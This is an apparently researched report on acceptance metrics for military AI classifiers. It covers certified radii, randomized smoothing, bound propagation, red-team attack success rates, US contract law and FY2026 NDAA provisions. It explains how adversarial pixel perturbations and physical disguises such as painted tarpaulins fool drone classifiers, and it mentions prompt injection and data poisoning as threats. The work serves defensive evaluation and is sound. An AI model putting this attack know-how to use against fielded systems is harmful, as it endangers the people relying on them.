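# Certified Robustness Radii and Attack Success Rates as Acceptance Metrics for Military AI

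## Robustness figures as acceptance criteria in defence contracts

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when somebody alters its inputs on purpose. Armed forces care about it because they use models in places where opponents have strong reasons to interfere. For example, a surveillance drone's image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories, might correctly label an aerial photograph of a military truck. An attacker could then brighten some pixels and darken others, each by too little for a person to notice, and cause the classifier to label the same truck a civilian bus. An input altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong output is called an adversarial example.

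Before it pays for a classifier, a defence ministry wants evidence that an attacker cannot easily fool it by altering its input. The ministry can ask for a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size alters the output. It can also hire a red team, a group that plays the attacker, and count how often the team succeeds. Both methods produce a number that the ministry can write into the contract.

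### What the figures measure

Every robustness figure depends on a threat model, which is a set of stated assumptions about what an attacker can change, what they know and what resources they have. An intruder on a drone's data link can change any pixel in the image, while a truck driver with a tarpaulin can greatly change how the truck looks but nothing else in the scene. Some attackers have a copy of the model and others see only its outputs. They may have an afternoon or a year to work on the attack.

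For digital changes, the usual threat model limits the distance between the original image and the altered one. If δᵢ is the change to the i-th pixel value, the ℓ2 distance is √(Σδᵢ²), the square root of the summed squared changes, and the ℓ∞ distance is max|δᵢ|, the largest single change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each scaled in this example to run from 0 to 1. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, an attacker may shift every value by four of the 255 brightness steps, which produces an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the attacker could shift one value by half its range or every value by about a third of one brightness step. A contract that states a radius without the type of distance, the image size and the pixel scale leaves the requirement undefined.

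The certified radius is the distance around one input within which a proof shows that the model's output cannot change. Proof methods compute it either by tracking limits on the values inside the network or by taking a vote over noisy copies of the input. Because the radius describes only one input, and the model's output for that input may be wrong, buyers look at certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least a stated size. The corresponding measure from testing is accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attacks that were tried.

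Neither number is quite what the buyer wants to know, which is the share of test inputs that the model would classify correctly under every change the threat model allows. Call that the true figure. It lies between the other two:

certified accuracy ≤ true figure ≤ accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change, because it counts only correctly classified inputs with a valid proof that they withstand all such changes. It may be lower than true robust accuracy because the proof method can be too coarse to certify some robust inputs. Accuracy under attack cannot be lower than true robust accuracy, since an input that withstands every permitted change also withstands whatever the red team tried. It may be higher because the team can miss a change that would have caused an error.

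Suppose a buyer tests 1,000 images. The model classifies 900 of them correctly before any attack. A proof covers 480 of those at the required radius, and attacks within the same radius make the model misclassify 270. Certified accuracy is 48 per cent and accuracy under attack is 63 per cent. The gap of 15 percentage points is the 150 images that nobody has proved safe or successfully attacked. A better proof method or a stronger attack would narrow it without any change to the model.

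Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack bracket a model's true robust accuracy only if both are measured on the same model, with the same images and threat model, and the proof is free of errors. A certified accuracy for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 and a red-team result for painted tarpaulins do not form a bracket, because they measure robustness to different threats. A valid bracket also applies only to the test images, so a claim about images from next year's deployment needs a further argument that they will resemble the tested ones.

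Red teams more often report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked inputs, on which the attacker reached the stated goal. In the example, the attackers succeeded on 270 of the 900 images that the model had classified correctly, a rate of 30 per cent. If they made ten attempts on each image and 540 of the 9,000 attempts succeeded, the rate per attempt is 6 per cent. A supplier could truthfully report either figure, but the model would meet a contractual ceiling of 10 per cent only if the rate were measured per attempt.

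### From requirement to remedy

A defence contract can use a robustness figure as an acceptance criterion, a measurable condition that a system must meet before the buyer takes it over. One contract might require certified accuracy of at least 60 per cent at a stated ℓ2 radius on images that the government has withheld from the contractor. Another might cap the attack success rate per image at 5 per cent for a red team with a copy of the model and 200 hours of work. The buyer or an independent laboratory runs the test, and the buyer accepts or rejects the system based on the result.

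The buyer has to secure the access needed for the test beforehand. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), issued in February for US government test teams, notes that the government sometimes cannot query a model in isolation, let alone examine its internal structure. A red team can then attack only the whole system, and the buyer has little means of checking a proof about the model. Contractors may also treat training data and model details as intellectual property. The department suggests that programmes might solicit bids with different levels of disclosure, so that the buyer can weigh the price of disclosure against the testing it saves.

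Acceptance limits the buyer's remedies for defects. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the general rulebook for US government purchasing, the long-standing inspection clause for fixed-price supply contracts (52.246-2) allows the government to reject non-conforming goods or require their correction. Once the government accepts the goods, its decision is conclusive except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, and anything else for which the contract provides. A latent defect is one that existed at acceptance but that a reasonable inspection would not have discovered. The standard terms for commercial products (52.212-4) have also required the government to act within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect or should have done so, and before any substantial change in the item's condition that the defect did not itself cause. An overhaul of the regulation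 began in April 2025, so the wording in the particular contract needs checking. Prototype agreements outside the regulation carry whatever remedies the parties write into them.

Under these rules, the choice of figure affects the buyer's legal position if a flaw emerges after acceptance. Suppose a model passes a contractual red-team test with an attack success rate of 4 per cent, and two years later a newly published attack works on most images. The contractor can reply that the contract required a result against a specified team with a specified budget, and that the model achieved it. The buyer would have to show that the weakness breached some other promise in the contract. Suppose instead that the contract required a certified accuracy, and an error is later found in the program that computed the proofs. If the model fell short of the required figure from the start, the buyer has a stronger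 argument for a latent defect, though the contractor may answer that a reasonable inspection would have included a check of the proofs. In both cases, an express warranty with a stated period and a duty to retrain the model would give the buyer a clearer remedy than an argument about what inspectors should have noticed.

The Department of Defense points out that a model's performance changes each time developers retrain it, by an amount they generally cannot predict. A robustness figure therefore applies only to the version tested, and each update requires a new test. Under the commercial terms, if the buyer has retrained the model, the seller may also object that the item has changed substantially since delivery.

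### Two meanings of robustness in US guidance

The February 2025 guidebook notes that technical communities define "robustness" differently, which directly affects such clauses. Some use it to mean insensitivity to small changes in input, while others use it to mean worst-case performance that is still acceptably good. The Department of Defense adds that, from the standpoint of the mission, a system is robust to the extent that it avoids unacceptable performance across the whole mission context. A certified radius measures robustness in the first sense. It contributes to the second only where small input changes cause the worst case, which they do not for a drone that fails in fog or over snow.

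The guidebook's chapter on certification separates the two meanings. It uses "brittleness" for sensitivity to small changes and reserves "model robustness" for worst-case performance. A contractor who answers a "robustness" requirement with a table of certified radii could therefore be supplying what a certifying official would consider evidence about brittleness. Naming the property and the threat model in the requirement avoids this confusion.

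The department's guidance on methods gives some support to each side of the later argument, since a programme office could cite one chapter in favour of requesting mathematical proofs and a later one in favour of not relying on them. The department expects testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, because standard statistical test designs assume that a system behaves smoothly between the tested points, and machine-learning models often do not. It recommends red-team searches for failures between those points. It also lists formal methods, which apply mathematical proof techniques to software, among the new approaches to testing AI. It notes that these methods can sometimes bound a trained model's worst-case errors, but describes their application to machine learning as still largely a research area.

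The department says a common failure is to set model specifications or contractor rewards that do not serve the mission. Its hypothetical example is a detector that samples the air for chemical agents. If the contractor is rewarded for a high probability of detecting an attack, training will penalise missed attacks heavily, and false alarms will tend to rise, possibly until troops can no longer use the device. Adding the false alarm rate to the reward formula does not solve the problem if the relative weights differ from those commanders would choose. The department advises testers to find out what the developers are maximising and to alert the programme manager to any mismatch with the mission.

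Robustness figures are open to the same distortion. A classifier that answers "no target" to every picture has an unlimited certified radius, because no alteration can change its output. If 95 per cent of the test pictures contain no target, its certified accuracy is 95 per cent at any radius, and no red team can make it give a different answer. Yet a drone that relied on it would be useless, because it would never find a target. A workable contract has to pair any robustness figure with requirements on ordinary performance, such as the share of real targets found, and has to fix the mix of test images so that one easy category cannot determine the result.

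The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and warns that technical progress can quickly overtake a fixed metric. Its example of a better approach is the department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires senior officials to review certain systems and sets no numerical threshold. The directive needed only minor changes in 2023.

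That warning concerns written policy, which has to last for years and cover many systems, not the figures in a contract. For the requirements of a particular system, the Department of Defense recommends measurable goals and formal methods whenever possible, with careful records of the methods' assumptions. The two positions are consistent if policy governs how a programme chooses its threat model and threshold, and the contract then states the numbers. Goodhart's law still applies to the contract, because a supplier who knows the exact radius or the exact list of attacks can tune the model to them.

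### Congress and the procurement lever

In the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, Congress instructed the Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War, to write security rules for the AI it buys. The law took effect on 18 December 2025. The United States Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring that ensure resilience against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". The section lists model tampering and instructions hidden in a language model's input among the threats. It does not name adversarial examples against image classifiers, but "unauthorized manipulation" is wide enough to include them. A report to Congress on the department's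 existing practices was due by 31 August 2026.

The provision that bears most directly on contracts is the United States Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). It requires a security framework that covers, among other risks, adversarial tampering with AI systems and data poisoning (the corruption of training data). The Secretary of Defense must then bind contractors to the framework by amending the department's supplement to the acquisition regulation or by a similar step. Requirements must be proportionate to risk, and the Secretary must weigh the security gained against the slowing of AI development. Covered technology includes software for evaluating a model's trustworthiness, so a program that produces robustness proofs could itself fall under the rules.

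Neither section sets a certified radius, a minimum accuracy under attack or a maximum attack success rate. An individual programme may already have written one into a contract or solicitation, but no public example is available to use as a model clause. A figure could also come from section 1533 of the act, which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), calls for a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and testing procedures.

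The first status report under section 1513 was due in mid-June 2026. *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, later observed that the date had passed and it was still unclear what the framework would do. Public reporting does not make clear whether the department has issued the framework or the policy under section 1512. Congress also told the department to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, its existing programme for checking contractors' cyber defences, but that programme may itself change. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reported that in September 2026 officials were reviewing contractors' comments on how to reform it.

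Staffing is a further constraint because government staff must judge the evidence. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. The auditors found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026, and that 29 of 64 planned efforts remained incomplete in April. That office does not run acceptance tests, so these figures are only an indirect sign of how well individual programmes could examine a supplier's proof or red-team report.

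The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) makes the fullest case for using contracts in this way. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that procurement can turn general commitments about military AI into practice, "but only if deliberately structured to do so". They argue that a military has leverage early in the process, when it can make its requirements explicit, testable and suitable for a contract. The signed contract then fixes what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which failures. They urge states to publish their expectations of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols, and to keep an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims.

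Goussac and Boulanin base this on policy documents, research literature, interviews and a closed workshop, and they acknowledge that it is difficult to establish how states apply their commitments in accelerated procurement. Their argument supports putting verifiable evidence into contracts but does not settle which evidence, and there are four main views on that question. The first is that buyers should accept a model on a proven radius, because a valid proof covers attacks that nobody has yet invented. The second is that they should accept it on measured attack success, because a red team can try what a real opponent would do. Third, critics of certification argue that a guarantee against small pixel changes misleads a buyer whose opponents use paint, decoys and bad weather. The fourth view is that this narrow guarantee should be only one item in an assurance case, a structured argument,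 backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

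## The case for accepting on a proven radius

A robustness requirement is a claim about every change the threat model permits. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, an attacker can set each value in a 224 by 224 colour image to any of up to nine brightness levels. The number of possible altered images has more than 143,000 digits, and a red team can try only a minute fraction of them. Finding one that changes the label refutes the claim for the original image, but finding none leaves the claim open, because somebody else may search better. A valid proof settles the question for all the altered images at once, including any produced by attack methods not yet invented.

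Even a thorough search can miss an attack. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) tested a small network that classifies handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to a tenth of the brightness range. They used projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. After 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, the network still classified the worst image they had found as an eight. A red team that stopped there would have recorded a pass, but an exhaustive search found a change within the same limit that made the network classify the image as a two.

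Whole defences have failed in the same way. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers soon broke defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a network on its own outputs. Another group had argued that adversarial examples would rarely work in the physical world, because even a slight camera movement rotates and rescales the picture. A new attack then produced examples that survived both changes. Lecuyer and colleagues concluded that only defences with a theory behind them could end this cycle of new defences and new attacks.

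The cycle matters more to a defence ministry than to most buyers, because the ministry will field a model for years against opponents who have the time and money to study it. A new attack can overturn an old red-team result, but not a valid certificate, as long as the attacker stays within the radius. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) doubt that certificates make deployed models secure, but they write in *Position* that the guarantees do not depend on the method of attack. One of the paper's four authors works for Australia's defence science agency.

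The other main argument is that a third party can repeat the check. Two red teams with the same budget may report different success rates, because the result depends on their skill. An independent laboratory can rerun the calculation behind a proof on the same model and images. An annual research contest already works roughly like such a laboratory. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe how the organisers collect networks and properties in standard file formats, run every entrant's verifier on rented machines of equal cost, and publish the benchmarks and results. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers check each counterexample by running the network on it.

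A laboratory can also recheck the proof. *TorchLean* (2026) presents a checker written in Lean, a language in which a computer confirms every step of a proof. The checker takes an outside verifier's limits on the network's values, recalculates them, and rejects any that are tighter than it can justify. Verifiers can contain errors, so this check gives a buyer better evidence than a contractor's statement that its own tool reported success.

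### Randomized smoothing

Lecuyer and colleagues produced the first certificates for a network large enough to classify ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. They took the idea from differential privacy, which adds noise to the results of database queries so that no result reveals much about any one record. If the image is the database and the pixels are its records, the same noise limits how far an attacker can move the network's average output by altering pixels. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) replaced the privacy argument with a direct one and obtained a much larger radius from the same votes.

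Their method starts with any classifier f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds random noise ε to the input x many times and returns the label that f gives most often:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that each pixel value receives its own normally distributed noise, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ.

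The noisy copies of an image form a cloud centred on that image. An attacker who adds a change δ to the image shifts the whole cloud by δ without changing its shape. If the length of δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the base classifier f receives nearly the same mix of pictures. If the length is one tenth of σ, the share of the cloud in any set of pictures changes by at most about 4 percentage points. The share of votes for "truck" therefore cannot fall by more than about 4 points, however erratic f is.

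To find the exact radius, suppose that f labels the noisy copies "truck" with probability p, and that nothing else is known about f. The proof looks for the worst case, a base classifier that gives "truck" a share p before the move and the smallest possible share after it. At a point that lies u away from x, the density of the moved cloud divided by that of the original cloud is

exp((δ·u − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ²)

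This ratio depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of the attack. The worst-case classifier answers "truck" where the ratio is lowest, so its "truck" region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Statisticians call this step the Neyman-Pearson argument.

The problem now has a single dimension. Along the direction of δ, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. The boundary has to lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from x for "truck" to start with a share of p. When the attacker moves the centre a distance ‖δ‖ towards the boundary, the share of votes for "truck" is still at least

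Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

"Truck" keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which happens when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The certified radius in ℓ2 distance is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Cohen and colleagues also proved that this formula gives the largest radius the vote alone can guarantee. For any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote would give a different answer. If the runner-up label's share is also known to be small, a slightly more general formula gives a larger radius.

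In practice, p has to be estimated from a sample. Suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "truck". The observed share is 0.99, but the true probability could be a little lower. With a failure probability α of 0.001, the lower bound on p is about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, the radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or just over 1.14. An attack of length 0.5 would leave "truck" with at least 90 per cent of the votes, and an attack of length 1.0 with at least 61 per cent. A change of length 1.14 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image shifts every value by about three quarters of one brightness step.

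The procedure that Cohen and colleagues used first classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to pick the likely winning label, then classifies 100,000 fresh copies to estimate that label's share. If the lower bound on the share is above one half, the procedure returns the label and a radius. Otherwise it abstains. The radius is much smaller when the vote is less lopsided. With the same σ, a lower bound of 0.75 certifies a radius of only 0.34.

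Doubling σ doubles R for a given vote share, but the added noise also hides detail in the picture, so the vote becomes closer or goes to the wrong label. More noise therefore does not always give a larger radius. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images because a network that has seen only clean ones may not classify noisy ones well. The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier running alone, so a ministry that accepts a model on this evidence has to field the voting system.

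### Bound propagation

Bound propagation works through the network layer by layer, without sampling, and calculates limits on every value the network can produce over a whole set of inputs. These include limits on the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival. If the lower limit on the margin is above zero for every rival, no attack within the set can change the label.

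A toy network with one input shows how the method works and where it loses precision. Its hidden neurons use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Two neurons compute the same quantity, and the output layer subtracts one from the other:

m = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.4

The margin m is clearly always 0.4. In a real network, such cancellations are hidden among millions of weights, and a verifier can establish them only by calculation.

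The simplest calculation uses intervals. For a layer that computes Wz + b, where the inputs z lie in a box with centre μ and half-width r, the outputs lie in a box with centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. If x runs from 1 to 2, each hidden neuron has a centre of 1.5 and a half-width of 0.5. The output then has a centre of 1.5 − 1.5 + 0.4 = 0.4 and a half-width of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the margin lies between −0.6 and 1.4. These limits are correct but useless, because they do not rule out a negative margin. They are this wide because interval arithmetic does not account for the two neurons always moving together, and so includes cases where one is 1 while the other is 2.

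Linear relaxation keeps that connection. It bounds each neuron's output between two straight-line functions of its input and carries those functions through the network, so matching terms can cancel. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes CROWN, the most widely used version. When x runs from 1 to 2, ReLU(x) is exactly x, so the margin is x − x + 0.4. The x terms cancel, and the linear bounds give 0.4, which proves the property.

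The result is worse when x runs from −1 to 1, because ReLU bends at zero and no single straight line matches it. Researchers call such a neuron unstable. The line (x + 1)/2 lies on or above the ReLU curve throughout this range, and any line ax with a slope a between 0 and 1 lies on or below it. The lowest possible margin takes the lower line for the first neuron and the upper line for the second:

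m ≥ ax − (x + 1)/2 + 0.4 = (a − ½)x − 0.1

The best choice is a = ½, which gives a lower limit of −0.1. A slope of 0 or 1 gives −0.6, no better than intervals. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically (its α is a slope, not a failure probability). Here even the best slope does not quite prove the property, although the property is true.

The verifier can close the gap by splitting the range of x at 0. From −1 to 0, both neurons output zero, and from 0 to 1, both output x. The margin is exactly 0.4 in each case, and the two cases cover the whole range, so the proof is complete. This method is called branch and bound. The verifier calculates bounds, splits any case it cannot settle, and repeats. Given unlimited time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

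Verification can be slow because each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, and twenty of them can produce more than a million. Good verifiers avoid most of this work by dropping a case as soon as its lower limit rises above zero. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. But the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, and verifiers do run out of time. Gowal and colleagues counted an image as attackable whenever their solvers failed to finish. A contract should adopt the same rule, or a supplier could leave the difficult images out of the calculation.

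### Training a model so that the proof succeeds

An ordinary network usually yields limits too loose to prove anything. Certified training addresses this by including the limits in the quantity that training minimises. Gowal and colleagues used the loss

L = κ·ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(ẑ, y)

Here ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong answer, y is the correct label and z holds the network's scores for the unaltered image. The vector ẑ holds the worst-case scores, which are the lowest possible for the correct label and the highest possible for every other label. The weight κ starts at 1 and gradually declines, so that the network learns the task first. The permitted change to the image grows gradually from zero.

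Gowal and colleagues calculated ẑ with plain intervals, the loosest of the methods above, and still beat methods that used tighter limits. Intervals need only about as much computing as two runs of the network, which leaves more for larger models and careful tuning. A network trained in this way also adapts until its interval limits become tight. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the share of test images without a proof of correct classification fell from the previous best of 3.67 per cent to 2.23 per cent. Eight years later, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), intervals are still at the core of all the leading certified training methods.

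Newer training methods combine proof with attack. SABR searches for a damaging change, then calculates interval limits for a small box around it instead of for the full set of permitted changes. MTL-IBP adds a penalty from an actual attack to a penalty from the interval limits. In both cases, a verifier still has to check the finished network over the full set.

Certified training lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs (clean accuracy), often by a lot. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object to reporting one configuration per method, since a developer can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy by changing a few settings. They searched automatically for the best combinations of the two across the whole range. With better tuning, one older method, CROWN-IBP, gained nearly 6 percentage points of clean accuracy over the best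 published results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. At the larger of the two radii tested on CIFAR-10, they found only marginal progress since interval training began. The trade-off gives a buyer another reason to pair certified accuracy with a requirement on ordinary performance.

Kaulen and colleagues also report that researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the same images that they use for the final test. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images instead, every method they tried did worse. Tuning on the test images leaves the proofs valid, but the certified accuracy no longer predicts performance on new images. Suppliers' figures could be inflated in the same way, which is a strong reason for the government to withhold its acceptance images from the contractor.

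### Networks with a built-in limit

Lipschitz-bounded networks have the guarantee built in. A function has a Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to certify a classification when L is known. For ℓ2 distance, the certified radius is the gap between the two highest scores, divided by √2·L. With L = 1 and a gap of 0.7, the radius is about 0.5, and the calculation takes a single run of the network. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L for most ordinary networks, but ten layers with a constant of 2 each give an L of 1,024, which makes the radius close to zero. Designers therefore hold every layer to a constant of 1 and train the network to produce wide gaps. This rules out some popular components, including standard attention layers, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026),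 in *LipNeXt*, still built Lipschitz-bounded networks with one to two billion parameters.

Randomized smoothing relies on the same property. Cohen and colleagues note that the noise limits the change in Φ⁻¹(p) to at most 1/σ per unit of distance. To overturn the majority, an attacker has to reduce Φ⁻¹(p) to zero, which takes a distance of at least σΦ⁻¹(p).

### What the contractor has to disclose

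The choice of method determines how much a contractor must reveal. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that randomized smoothing requires only the ability to submit inputs to the model and read its outputs. A government laboratory could therefore add the noise, count the labels and calculate the radius without seeing the model's weights.

Even so, the laboratory has to be able to query the model directly, and the Department of Defense has warned that test teams sometimes cannot. If they can send images only through a drone's camera and image-processing software, the noise that reaches the model may not match what the theorem assumes. The contractor's cooperation also matters, because a model that has never trained on noisy images will probably have small radii.

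Bound propagation and independent checks of a Lipschitz constant both require the architecture, every weight and any image preprocessing. A ministry could ask a laboratory to examine the model under a confidentiality agreement, or send inspectors to watch the verifier run on the contractor's premises. If the contractor runs it alone and delivers only a table of radii, the buyer loses much of the benefit of a check that others can repeat. Fuller access gives the buyer a guarantee with no failure probability, whereas each smoothing certificate has a small chance α of being wrong.

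The distance named in the contract also favours some methods over others. Gaussian smoothing and most Lipschitz networks certify ℓ2 changes, while interval training usually targets ℓ∞ changes. The two do not convert well. For example, the ℓ2 radius of 1.14 from the smoothing example does not cover a shift of one brightness step in every value. A programme office that copies a distance from a research paper may unintentionally determine which method its suppliers use.

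Contractors apply noise training, certified training and Lipschitz layers while building a model, and cannot add any of them at the acceptance test without retraining. A ministry that wants to accept on a proven radius therefore has to say so in the solicitation, because if it first asks for a proof at delivery, it is likely to receive radii close to zero.

### Who argues for proof in defence

Researchers who develop these methods mostly write about measuring robustness and seldom about contracts. Brau and colleagues come close to proposing an acceptance rule when they argue that a safety-critical system is only as reliable as the measurement of its robustness, and that a set of known test cases gives no assurance about the changes it omits.

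*The AI arms race will be won on mathematical proof* (Defense One, 2025) makes the boldest case for proof to a military audience. It is a commentary by Anjana Rajan and Jonathan Ring, who held senior technology security posts at the White House from 2022 to 2025. They compare testing to inspecting a chain one link at a time, which becomes less reliable as the chain grows. A proof shows that the first link holds and that each link's strength carries over to the next, so it covers a chain of any length. In their main military example, an air defence system in the Taiwan Strait has seconds to classify a missile while China corrupts its sensor data through an undiscovered flaw. They argue that no amount of red-teaming can secure such a system.

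Their evidence comes mostly from conventional software. In the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), researchers proved properties of a quadcopter's flight software, and expert hackers then failed to compromise it. This result transfers only partly to a trained classifier. Engineers can specify what flight software must never do, such as obey a command from an unauthorised sender, but nobody can specify in pixel values what makes a picture a truck. Certifying a radius avoids this problem because it requires proving only that the label stays the same near a particular image.

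Rajan and Ring also claim that a proof guarantees the intended behaviour under any conditions, even ones nobody has imagined. The guarantee does cover unimagined attacks, but only those inside the radius. They acknowledge that a proof starts from stated assumptions, and an opponent is free to break these. Their argument that AI systems learn and adapt too quickly for testers also counts against proof, because retraining voids a certificate just as it voids a red-team result.

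DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* programme funds research into guarantees for AI itself. Its programme page sets out the hypothesis that mathematical foundations, combined with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee what an AI system is able to do, and when and why. The 2024 solicitation planned two phases of 18 months each. Some teams develop theory, and others test its predictions on openly available models such as Llama. For individual problems, a prediction must fall within 5 per cent of the measured result. The solicitation lists Lipschitz continuity among the promising tools.

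The work is still under way. In December 2025, the software company Kitware announced a $3.7 million contract to build the programme's evaluation software (*Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*, 2025). A keynote at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning reviewed the work after one year. In *Combining theory and benchmarks*, Shafto says that AI models are evaluated almost entirely empirically, with essentially no way to guarantee or even predict how a model will perform once deployed.

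The Artificial Intelligence Quantified programme, like the case for accepting on a proven radius, is based on the premise that test scores alone cannot justify confidence in a fielded system. But the programme aims to predict how well generative models will perform on untested tasks, and its solicitation sets no radius within which an attacker must fail. If it succeeds, a buyer would know more about a model's general competence but would still need a separate certificate against deliberate manipulation.

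## The case for accepting on measured attack success

An enemy will attack whichever part of a drone is weakest, but a certificate covers only the step in which a model turns pixel values into a label. The mission also depends on the camera, the software that prepares the pictures, the data link and the computers that store the model. A red team can attack any of these, alone or in combination. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, who manages red-teaming research at DARPA, complains that work on AI security has been "overly focused on the model".

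A red team also doesn't need the model's weights or a mathematical definition of the task. It can attack a tracker, a language model or a proprietary classifier through the same inputs an enemy would use. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes a test procedure from the French research programme Confiance.ai and notes that formal proof may be infeasible for models that are too complex or lack a formal specification.

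Measured attack success can be reported in units that a commander already uses. A brigade can get a much better estimate of how many trucks its drones will miss from a test in which painted tarpaulins hid 12 of 40 trucks than from an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

### Attackers who need not keep changes small

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes what real attackers are free to do. Under the tightest rule it considers, the attacker is given a picture and may make only changes that nobody can see. A looser rule allows any change that preserves the content. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the video to evade copyright software, and viewers will not mind. Other attackers build an input from scratch, though it may have to look innocent or carry a payload such as working malware. A thief trying to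 unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can present anything.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or system in which an attacker would need to make an invisible change, and found no compelling example. Subtlety can help an attacker avoid detection or deny responsibility, but an attacker who fails with a subtle change can try an obvious one. In the best-known scenario in the research, someone slightly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. Knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning, and works in any light and from any angle.

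They also objected to measuring changes to an image by ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it produces a large distance by either measure. A limit on distance can therefore exclude changes that a person would hardly notice.

The argument also applies to a truck crew hiding from a drone. The crew cares only whether the drone reports a truck, not whether the paint looks odd. Subtlety matters more if an analyst also reviews the pictures, because a strange pattern could draw attention to the vehicle.

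Gilmer and colleagues wrote about civilian systems and called their scenarios sketches. Their argument supports testing with realistic attacks, but it does not show that the resulting score is reliable. They warn that a score based on one attack algorithm can make a model look much safer than it is.

The same concern with realism now drives US military research. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a solicitation for research proposals, points out that most published attacks assume full control of the model's input and unrestricted access to its weights, but an enemy in the field may have neither. Attack success rates measured in the laboratory can therefore overstate the danger when the tests give the attacker too much control. They can also understate it when the tests rule out visible changes and computer intrusion.

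### From attack software to the test range

The acceptance test that needs the fewest resources runs attack software on stored images. Awadid and Robert describe a procedure in which the requirement sets a maximum tolerable deviation in the model's behaviour at a stated intensity of disturbance. An engineer chooses a tool, applies the disturbance to the test set and compares the model's performance on the altered and unaltered images. The tools include projected gradient descent, other attacks, blur and dead pixels. The model meets the requirement if the deviation is within the limit.

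If the deviation is slightly too large, the engineer can reduce the intensity until the model passes. This is useful for finding the range of conditions a model can handle, but a contract must fix the intensity, because almost any model will pass if the disturbance is weak enough. Partners in the French programme have tried the procedure on weld inspection and demand forecasting, but the detailed results are confidential.

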